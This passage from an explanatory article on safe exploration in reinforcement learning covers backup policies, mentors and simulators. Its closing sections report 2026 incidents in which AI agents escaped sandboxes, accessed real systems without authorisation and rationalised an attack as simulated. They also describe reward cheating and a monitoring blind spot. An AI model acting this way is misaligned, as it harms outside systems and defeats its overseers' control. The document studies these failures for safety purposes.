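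The estimate comes from a model learned from all the agent's data so far. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks that each predict what will happen next. The more their predictions differ, the more uncertain the model is, and SOOPER adds a penalty for this uncertainty to the expected cost. An action that leads to unfamiliar states therefore has a high estimated cost until the agent has gathered data nearby.

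The learner plans its behaviour inside the same model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the backup policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of what the backup would earn from there. This gives the learner a reason to find behaviour that is better than the backup policy and doesn't trigger a handover. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because data from these states can show that more actions are safe.

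Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. They also bound the regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the budget. Over N episodes, the total regret grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ is the most information that the data can provide about the environment. If Γ were constant, running 100 times as many episodes would reduce the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth. But Γ grows with the number of episodes, so this bound approaches zero only if Γ grows slowly enough.

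Both results need considerable prior knowledge:

- The backup policy must meet the budget in every environment that the agent's initial model considers possible.
- The real environment must be among these, and must remain so, with high probability, as the model improves.
- The environment, the rewards and the costs must change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants.
- The designer must know a bound on how irregular the environment is.
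- Random disturbances must follow a normal distribution.

The theory also assumes that the best policy stays at least slightly below the budget.

Like ZO-LBPG's harmlessness limit, the budget applies to an average, so an agent with a budget of 1 would meet it if 99 episodes out of 100 used 0 and the last used 100. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees for particular states and learning from a single run without resets as future work. For a helicopter that must never crash, the present guarantee is enough only if the budget is small enough to make a crash sufficiently unlikely.

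### What SOOPER did in practice

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a race car. They trained each backup policy under altered physics and then let the agent learn under the true physics. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and usually averaged costs over 128 runs. In all five tasks, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. SOOPER also performed about as well as, or better than, any rival method that met the limit in the same task.

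In one of the simulators, a robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it hits a vase or enters a hazard zone, so a run can include collisions and still stay within the budget.

The hardware trials used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre grew with the car's kinetic energy. The backup policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of this policy, and its measured costs stayed within the limit throughout. It also improved safely on a backup policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The simulator-based policy had driven the car during those recordings, so this version also depended on prior knowledge.

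The algorithm also kept costs within the limit when the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to the actions, which range from −1 to 1, even though the noise violated the theory's assumptions and the backup policies had trained without it. However, the theorem does not strictly cover any of these experiments, because nobody can be sure that the neural networks' uncertainty estimates are right. In one task, a larger penalty for uncertainty kept costs reliably within the limit, while a smaller one gave higher rewards.

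### When the handover comes too late

A test for danger may trigger the backup policy only when it can no longer help. García and Fernández raised this objection to their own algorithm, PI-SRL, in their 2015 survey. PI-SRL switches to the backup policy only when the distance to the nearest known state exceeds a fixed threshold, and by then, they wrote, it may be too late. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) gives the example of a helicopter that is already about to crash when it enters an unknown state, so asking the teacher for help only postpones the accident.

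García and Fernández use a graded risk function. As the agent moves away from the states it knows, the probability that it follows the teacher's advice rises smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the threshold. They report that this prevented all crashes in the simulated helicopter task and all bankruptcies in a business simulator. They assume that the environment is reasonably smooth and that the teacher's actions are safe, or at least safer than random exploration.

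A graded function makes an early handover more likely, but not certain. If the agent has a 30 per cent chance of following the teacher at each of the last five steps before the threshold, it has a 17 per cent chance of reaching the threshold without doing so. Following the teacher's advice once may not be enough if the agent undoes its effect at the next step.

More importantly, the function still has PI-SRL's weakness of measuring unfamiliarity instead of danger. Tests that predict what would happen under the backup policy, such as those of Hans and colleagues and SOOPER, address this more directly. They can also trigger the backup too late, but only if the prediction is wrong.

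### When the backup is too cautious

The agent can explore only where the backup policy could rescue it, so a weak backup limits what the agent can learn. If the car's backup policy brakes half as hard as it could, the handover has to come at 80 metres instead of 40, and the learner never controls the car at full speed between those points. Hans and colleagues observed this in their turbine experiments. The backup policy from the teacher's short record was less safe than it could have been, so the agent rejected actions unnecessarily early and explored a smaller area.

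One solution is to add more backup policies. Suppose the car could also swerve around the wall, and needed only 25 metres to do it. A state would then be safe if either braking or swerving worked, so the learner could stay in control for longer. The method in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with several backup policies and uses reinforcement learning to train another, which enlarges the set of states in which the system can remain safe.

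SOOPER also uses the backup policy as a starting point for learning. Wendl and colleagues compared a trained backup with a hand-made one that only braked. In a task where a robot had to reach a small goal, braking kept the costs within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly than one whose backup had been trained to reach a larger goal. Agents that had to learn the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes with either backup. A good backup policy therefore contains knowledge of how to do the task as well as how to avoid harm.

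Pessimism about the backup can also fade with experience. In two of the tasks, the agent needed the backup policy less as training went on. When the researchers let simulated episodes continue after a handover, the agent kept incurring high costs because nothing in its training discouraged it from relying on the backup.

### When the backup is itself untested

A backup policy takes control when the learner gets into an unusual situation, which the backup may never have faced. A helicopter controller's crash-free record in calm flight is little evidence that it can recover from a steep tilt that only a learner would attempt.

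SOOPER makes the test more cautious where data are missing, because the estimated cost of following the backup policy rises with the model's uncertainty. If this estimate is reliable, the learner won't enter a state from which nobody knows whether the backup would work. A shield instead checks the backup in every state of the model. Both methods rely less on the backup policy and more on the model, which must be right about states that the real system has not yet visited.

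Engineers can sometimes test a backup policy directly. They can test a car's brakes on an empty track, at every speed and on wet and dry surfaces, before a learner drives the car. Recovering a helicopter from a steep tilt near the ground is much harder to test, because a failed test is the accident the backup policy is supposed to prevent.

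## Asking a mentor during learning

Demonstrations, models and backup policies all require somebody to supply knowledge before the agent needs it. A mentor is a person or program that the agent can ask for an action while it learns, so the mentor can help in situations that nobody foresaw. Kosoy points out that human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive, which is a reason to involve a person in the learning. If an agent faces ten unknown traps in a row and the mentor recognises them, the agent needs only ten answers to avoid them all.

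But the agent still has to know when to ask. If it asks at every step, the mentor makes all the decisions, and the mentor's knowledge doesn't help if the agent fails to ask at even one trap.

### Choosing when to ask

García and Fernández's survey describes two rules for when an agent asks its mentor for help, both from Clouse's 1997 method, Ask for Help. The first rule spreads the questions evenly over learning. An agent that asks on a random tenth of its steps has a 90 per cent chance of not asking when it reaches any particular trap.

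Under the second rule, the agent asks the mentor when it estimates similar returns for all actions. García and Fernández object that in a maze the true returns are similar almost everywhere, because the states are so well connected. The agent therefore keeps asking where little is at stake. Failing to ask where much is at stake is more dangerous. For example, a helicopter agent that has learned at high altitude that a steep tilt works well may also be confident about it near the ground, and so never ask.

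In other methods, the mentor watches the agent and decides when to step in. García and Fernández note that these methods have no rule for choosing the best moment, and that constant monitoring may take too much time or money. The mentor and the agent may also perceive different things. If a robot's camera misses a change that a person would see, that change cannot prompt the robot to ask for help.

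### Delegating to the mentor

Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, comes with a proof that its rule for asking works. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor chooses and performs the action, and the agent observes both the action and its result. The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that leads into a trap.
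- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than some number ε.

The mentor can otherwise be mediocre. If every action is safe, even a mentor that acts at random qualifies, provided ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to the mentor would avoid traps but might get little reward, so the agent has to learn which of the mentor's actions are best.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives the transition probabilities of the environment and describes how the mentor behaves in it, and one of them must be true. At first, the agent considers all of them equally likely. It then repeats these steps:

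1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current probabilities, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the probabilities and deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

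The check works as long as the true hypothesis is on the list. If the mentor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, then the real mentor might take that action too, and a mentor that never enters traps takes only safe actions. In the pair of environments where either a or b leads to a trap, the agent begins by delegating, because the mentor would never take a under one hypothesis and would never take b under the other. The mentor's choice then rules out one hypothesis, and the agent doesn't have to ask again.

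Kosoy proves that each delegation provides, on average, at least a certain amount of information. Uncertainty over a finite list is limited, so delegations must eventually become rare.

How rare depends on the discount factor γ. Rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away count for little, so this number is roughly how far ahead the agent plans. The regret grows at most in proportion to

(1/(1 − γ))^(3/4),

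and the number of delegations in proportion to

(1/(1 − γ))^(1/4).

If γ is 0.9999, the agent plans about 10,000 steps ahead. If we ignore constants, it loses about 1,000 of a possible 10,000 units of reward, or 10 per cent, and delegates about 10 times. If it planned 100 million steps ahead, it would lose about 1 per cent and delegate about 100 times.

But the constants can be large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, ε is 0.1, and a recoverable mistake loses about one unit of reward. The regret bound is then about 90 times higher, even if the one constant Kosoy leaves unspecified is only 1. With these numbers, the bound exceeds the total possible reward unless the agent plans more than about 64 million steps ahead.

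The agent deletes unlikely hypotheses because even an absurdly unlikely one could otherwise force it to delegate. But it may delete the true hypothesis by mistake, and then the check no longer protects it. With N hypotheses and a deletion threshold of η, Kosoy shows that the probability of this is at most η(N − 1), which is 0.9 per cent for ten hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001. A lower threshold is safer but leads to more delegation.

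The most demanding requirement is that somebody has to provide a finite list of complete descriptions of the environment and the mentor, one of which is exactly right. Providing this list requires some of the formal specification that the mentor was supposed to replace.

### Survival as the objective

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without such a list. Their agent receives a series of inputs that describe its situation, and for each one it either chooses an action or asks the mentor. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids a catastrophe at step t, given input x and no earlier catastrophe. The agent's objective is to maximise the product of all the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

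Regret here compares the agent with its mentor instead of the best possible policy. If πᵐ is the mentor's policy, xₜ the input and yₜ the agent's action, the regret is

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where both products run over all T steps. For example, suppose the mentor would get through each step with probability 0.9999 and the agent with probability 0.999. Over 1,000 steps, the mentor would survive with a probability of about 90 per cent and the agent with about 37 per cent, so the regret is about 0.54.

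Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. This is stricter than the usual standard in online learning, where an agent must perform well while it is still learning but only its average regret per step must approach zero. An agent that takes a 1/√T risk of death at every step meets the usual standard, yet its chance of surviving a million steps is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is practically zero.

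The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether an accident happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

Here x is the current input, x′ is another input, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. The left side is how much the chance of survival changes if the agent uses the mentor's action for x′ instead of the right one for x. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, the agent's chance of survival falls by at most 0.002.

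This agent doesn't need to know L, unlike the algorithms that expand a safe set, but L still appears in the bound on its regret. So an owner can't calculate whether the risk of catastrophe is below 1 per cent without an upper limit on L.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

An agent that rarely asks questions is not safe in general, even with a perfect mentor and local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. So in some cases the agent will almost certainly not survive, although the mentor certainly would. This holds even if the agent knows L and every future input in advance.

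The proof uses inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and an agent with two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and in each section one action is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges but becomes riskier towards the middle, as fast as local generalisation allows, until its payoff is 1 − L/(2f). Because both actions are safe at the edges, either one can be the safe action in the next section, so the agent has to guess in every section it has not asked about.

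Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections have no answer, so the agent chooses wrongly on about 45 per cent of its steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but after 450,000 of them the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

This works only with the right number of sections. With a million sections, each wrong action would be 100 times less risky, and the agent would have about an 88 per cent chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses many more sections than questions but far fewer than steps.

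The mentor in this example has a very irregular policy, which may switch actions at any of thousands of boundaries. Most real experts are probably more predictable. A driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a certain distance has only one boundary, and an agent can locate it with a few questions.

### Mentors whose policies can be learned

Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for mentors of this more predictable kind. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways:

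- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for drivers with a single braking distance. In the impossibility proof it equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit.
- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even though some policy in the class is always right.

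A finite Littlestone dimension is enough by itself. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region, so that an adversary can't keep choosing inputs right next to the boundary.

The first of the algorithm's two rules is a version of Hedge, a standard method that gives every policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. The agent picks a policy at random according to these weights. It also occasionally asks the mentor, at random, so that it can keep correcting the weights.

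Under the second rule, the agent compares the current input with earlier inputs for which the mentor answered with the action it is now considering. If even the nearest one is too far away, the agent asks the mentor again. Hedge limits how often the agent differs from its mentor, and the distance check limits how much harm each difference can do.

If each input has n numbers, the regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one number per input and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 0.01, so the risk of catastrophe is at most about one percentage point higher than the mentor's. The agent asks 100,000 questions, which is a tenth of its steps.

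Plaut and colleagues conclude that if an agent can learn a class of policies without catastrophic risk, it can also learn that class with such risk, provided it can ask a mentor for help and local generalisation holds. They also prove that if every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, no algorithm can reliably avoid catastrophe while asking few questions, even when the policy class has finite VC dimension.

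### Environments with irreversible changes

The 2024 model covers only survival, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. In an MDP, the agent also has a task, and its actions determine which states it reaches. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

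Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start in the same state and each follows its own policy, so a permanent mistake can add to the agent's regret at every later step.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions when it sees the right answer every time. It can also learn from questions asked at random, but it makes more mistakes. If it asks on one step in ten, the bound on its mistakes is ten times what it would be for the steps with questions alone.
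2. Add the distance check, so that the agent asks in unfamiliar states. The resulting agent avoids catastrophe almost as well as its mentor.
3. Show that such an agent also earns almost as much reward as its mentor.

In the third step, the agent never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, whatever counts as a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving into particular states, which shows that the agent can't drift far from the states the mentor would have reached. The lost reward is at most T + 1 times the regret from the second step, measured by adding payoffs instead of multiplying them. Over 1,000 time steps, a regret of 0.0001 limits the loss to about 0.1.

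Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of values that describe a state. The average regret per step and the share of steps with questions therefore both approach zero, but very slowly if n is large. Ignoring constants and other factors, the bound on questions over a million steps is as follows:

| Values per state | Questions in a million steps |
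|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 316,000 |
| 12 | 588,000 |

The hovering helicopter has twelve values per state. By this formula, it would have to fly for 10²⁶ steps before the agent was asking on only a tenth of them. That many steps are needed because the agent may have to ask in every part of a twelve-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than always asking when n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

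In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for environments in which every mistake is recoverable, so the mentor is not what makes learning slow. With a mentor, permanent mistakes do not make the bound grow faster.

Kosoy's method requires a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could eventually ask its mentor for help in every state. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, which is more realistic because a robot never sees exactly the same situation twice. However, they guarantee only that their agent will do almost as well as its mentor, while Kosoy's can do much better.

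### What "no prior knowledge" means here

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues wrote that their agent "has no prior knowledge". They were contrasting it with methods that start with a policy known to be safe. The 2025 paper repeats the assumption. Taken literally, it seems to contradict the claim of García and Fernández that an agent can't avoid accidents in a high-risk environment without prior knowledge. But the agent relies on all of the following:

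- a mentor that answers whenever the agent asks, and that is as safe as the owner needs the agent to be
- a known class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn
- a measure of distance for which the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

The agent starts without knowing which actions are safe in its environment, but it learns this from the mentor. The mentor's advice is external knowledge in García and Fernández's sense, since their survey puts methods that ask for help in that category. The two positions are therefore compatible and differ only in what counts as prior knowledge.

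Even if prior knowledge means only what the agent has before it starts, the description is not quite accurate, because the policy class and the distance measure are both in place before the first step. The impossibility theorem shows that the class matters, since if the mentor's policy is unrestricted, even a perfect mentor can't protect an agent that rarely asks. This supports García and Fernández's claim and makes it more precise.

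PI-SRL, their helicopter algorithm, also relies on a predecessor of local generalisation, the assumption that similar states have similar best actions. It too uses distance to decide when it needs help. But PI-SRL varies its actions in search of better ones, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent only takes actions that the mentor has chosen in similar states. This makes the agent's safety easier to prove.

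### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The distance check works only if the agent can tell which situations are similar. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, X-ray spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, however, an agent that compared only size would wrongly treat them as alike. The agent must measure its distance from earlier questions perfectly, though it doesn't need a full description of what makes situations similar. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

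In practice, agents have to learn when to ask. *Ask-AC* (2022) describes an agent that asks for advice in states where it is uncertain. It needed 11.5 requests, compared with 21.7 for a simpler rule and 100 for a method under continuous supervision. In several complex environments it also learned more efficiently than the supervised agent, which had only followed the best path and often did badly away from it. But a low number of requests doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments, and in a high-risk environment the number of dangerous states in which it failed to ask matters more.

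*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has no contact with the expert during training. Once deployed, the agent must decide when to act alone and when to hand over control, even though the environment may have changed. The agents that Plaut and colleagues study can improve their judgement with every answer from the first step on, but this one has to get the decision right without having practised it.

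*AgentAbstain* (2026) is a similar test for agents that use language models to operate software tools. It covers eight types of situation in which the agent should refuse, ask for clarification or hold back a critical action. The reason to stop may appear only after the agent has started using its tools, and some actions are irreversible, so apologizing afterwards isn't enough. Agents are scored on acting when they should as well as on holding back, so they can't do well by refusing everything. In one task that called for holding back, leading models behaved in four different ways, only one of which was correct.

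These situations are also difficult for a distance check. Two tasks may look identical to the agent at first, even though one involves a file that nobody should delete. Plaut and colleagues' theory excludes this problem by assuming that the agent can observe the whole state.

### Mistakes, cost and delay

In Kosoy's method, a mentor's rare mistake can lead the agent to repeat it deliberately. Suppose a mentor mistakenly presses a dangerous button one time in a thousand. An accurate hypothesis about this mentor gives a probability of 0.001 that the mentor presses the button. Because that probability is above zero, the button can pass the agent's check. If the agent is following a hypothesis in which the button is useful, it will then press the button on purpose. This is why the theorem requires a mentor that never enters a trap.

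Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make mistakes, but an agent with no regret is only as safe as its mentor. They write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor that is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. Their proofs assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, which may not be true of a person whose answers change from day to day, or of two pilots who take turns.

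The answers also take the mentor's time. At ten seconds each, the 588,000 answers in the helicopter example would take more than 1,600 hours. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data, so the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. Recorded demonstrations could supply the routine answers and leave the mentor to handle unusual cases.

Both theories assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. In a system by Thomaz and Breazeal, which García and Fernández describe in their survey, the agent pauses for 1.5 seconds in each round so that a person can send advice. A moving car can't pause like this. At 20 metres per second it travels 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, so if it needs 40 metres to brake, it has to ask at least 70 metres before the wall. If it detects the danger when it is closer than that, it has to start braking without waiting for an answer.

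## Simulators and sealed training environments

A learner driver who can't wait for an instructor's answer can practise in an empty car park, where a wrong turn hits nothing. An agent can also make its mistakes where they do little or no harm. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described two ways to arrange this:

- In simulated exploration, the agent learns about danger in a simulator and then explores more cautiously in the real world.
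- In bounded exploration, the agent acts in the real world but stays in a region where even the worst action does limited harm or leaves time for a rescue.

In a simulator or a sealed environment, the agent can learn by trial and error without a teacher. But the designer has to know that the simulator includes the real dangers, or that the sealed environment's boundary will hold. Amodei and colleagues think that a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

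### What the simulator leaves out

An agent can crash a simulated helicopter a thousand times with no loss except some computing time, but it learns only about the dangers that somebody programmed into the simulator. If the simulated rotor never breaks, the agent may learn to jerk the controls in ways that would destroy a real rotor, and the simulator will reward these movements if they improve the flight.

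Amodei and colleagues thought agents would probably always need some real-world exploration, since a simulator can't perfectly reproduce many complex situations. They also warned that agents may learn the peculiarities of simulated accidents instead of how to recognise danger in general.

Engineers usually allow for a simulator's errors with domain randomisation, which means varying its physical properties during training, as Wendl and colleagues did for SOOPER's backup policy. The agent then looks for a policy that does well on average, but such a policy can still be unsafe in some versions of the simulator. Suppose a car's safety cost may be at most 1.5 per run, and the simulator has three equally likely versions. Fast driving has a safety cost of 0 in two of them and 3 in the third, where the road is slippery. The average is 1, so fast driving passes, but if the real road is slippery,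 the safety cost is 3, twice the limit.

In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ))·D.

Here γ is the discount factor, L limits how fast the expected future cost changes between similar states, and D is the average distance between the simulators' predicted next states and the real ones. If γ is 0.99 and L is 1, an average error of 0.01 per step can add 0.99 to the cost, because the errors accumulate.

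Nobody can calculate L or D without data from the real system, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. During training, it replaces the cost c(s, a) of taking action a in state s with

c(s, a) + λ·v(s, a),

where v is the variance of the simulators' predictions for the next state, added up over all the numbers that describe the state, and λ sets the agent's caution. If three simulators predict that a braking car will stop after 39, 40 and 41 metres, the variance is 1. If they predict 38, 40 and 48 metres, it is 28. With λ at 0.01, the extra cost is 0.01 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree.

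The proof that the real cost stays within its limit requires a large enough λ and a bounded mismatch between the simulators and reality. As and colleagues describe the range of simulated properties as a prior for the unknown real ones. But the simulators can all make the same wrong prediction. If none of them includes ice, they may all predict that the car will stop after 40 metres, so the penalty is zero on an icy road, where the agent needs it.

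### From the simulator to hardware

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the robot. Policies trained with SPiDR kept the cost within its limit on both machines. Those trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware.

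This limit, like SOOPER's budget, applies to an average cost, so falls are a better guide to individual accidents. The four-legged robot completed every trial without falling when it used SPiDR, but with RAMU, a rival method at its default settings, it completed about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest. For any single policy, though, ten trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

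In another test, As and colleagues replaced the real race car with a second simulator that included effects missing from the first. Of the methods they compared, only SPiDR stayed within the limit, so disagreement between simulators can give some protection even against effects that none of them contains.

The penalty can also keep the agent away from places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. This did little harm in the hardware tests, and the race car performed better because it drove more slowly and overshot its target less often. If the penalty rules out every policy, As and colleagues see only two remedies, a better simulator or safe learning on the real system, and SOOPER uses the second.

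### A boundary that has to hold

Amodei and colleagues illustrate bounded exploration with a quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, that experiments well above the ground. If something goes wrong, a person or another policy has time to rescue it.

Suppose a mistake sends the drone into free fall and the rescuer takes a second to react. By then the drone has fallen about 5 metres and is travelling at 10 metres per second. If the rescuer can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 10 metres to stop, so it must be at least 15 metres up when it begins to fall. A drone that dives under power needs more room. The designer must therefore base the boundary on the worst thing the agent can do, which requires knowledge of the drone and the rescuer.

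AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that write and run programs. They do this in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting other systems. The height needed to stop a fall stays the same as the drone learns, but a sandbox may become less secure during training, because the agent may get better at finding flaws in it as it learns more about software.

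The boundary also has to hold in every run, since even a tiny chance of escape adds up over thousands of runs.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents acted on real computer systems without permission while their developers were testing or training them. Most of the reported cases happened during evaluations, which measure what a model can do but, unlike training, don't change it.

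In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, they were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had intended them to stay in the sandbox.

On 30 July, Anthropic, the AI company Amodei now heads, reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the evaluations ran in another organisation's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. According to a letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office, the earliest case dated from April and went undetected for about three months. The UK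 government's AI Security Institute reported a further case in August, in which evaluators had deliberately given a Claude model internet access and it took actions they had not authorised.

The clearest case from a training run came on 20 September, when an OpenAI model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

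In its August report, Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes unauthorised, misaligned actions. Neither document calls these cases failures of safe exploration, and the evaluations don't fit the usual definition of exploration well because the models weren't being trained. But as in bounded exploration, the developers allowed dangerous behaviour because they trusted a boundary.

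The models also did not necessarily lack knowledge of the danger. The letter from Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic's account of one case, in which the model correctly reasoned that a step it planned would be a real attack if the environment was real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. This reverses the gap between simulator and reality, because the agent treated the real world as a simulator. As of August, Anthropic had not established how far its models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

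The evaluation had contributed by wrongly telling the models that they had no internet access, which made real systems look simulated. Anthropic now asks evaluators to give instructions instead, such as "You should not access the internet," because an instruction still applies if the boundary fails.

### The pauses in training

The Hugging Face incident in July happened during an evaluation, but it also interrupted training. OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Some training of Astra, the model that gives the report its title, also stopped, although Astra was not involved in the incident.

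Anthropic paused its outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review.

OpenAI paused frontier training again after the September breach. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic said it postponed pretraining new models by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Pretraining is the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of existing data.

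During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer would have to explain in advance why it believes the boundary will hold. OpenAI calls such safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

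### An offline copy of the web

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), describes an "offline world", a stored version of the web in which agents can still search, browse and use applications. This combines simulated and bounded exploration, since agents explore a simulated web inside a sandbox that limits what they can reach.

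In a stored copy of the web, an agent can behave badly without harming anyone, but it may learn to repeat the behaviour in settings where it does cause harm. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 environments in which models could score well by cheating. In later tests, where another language model simulated the results of every action, the trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training and more than several public Claude models.

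A training environment therefore also has to reward the right behaviour, which is hard to ensure on a large scale. In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10 per cent of them, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the summer's incidents, but does not consider them the only cause.

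The sandbox's boundary also needs testing, but if the model gets through it during a test, it has escaped. Anthropic recommends that evaluators ask the model to try to get out under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and that they tell it to stop if it succeeds. This test is also a form of bounded exploration, and it is only as safe as the outer sandbox.

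OpenAI used teams of agents to test its own environments, which had a few outside connections for technical purposes. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these connections. OpenAI has since applied fixes and tightened its restrictions. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all of these further weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

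Both companies now use several layers of protection. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the same lesson from the Hugging Face incident, but adds that training still depends more on sandboxes and monitoring than deployment does, because developers are less certain how the model will behave at that stage.

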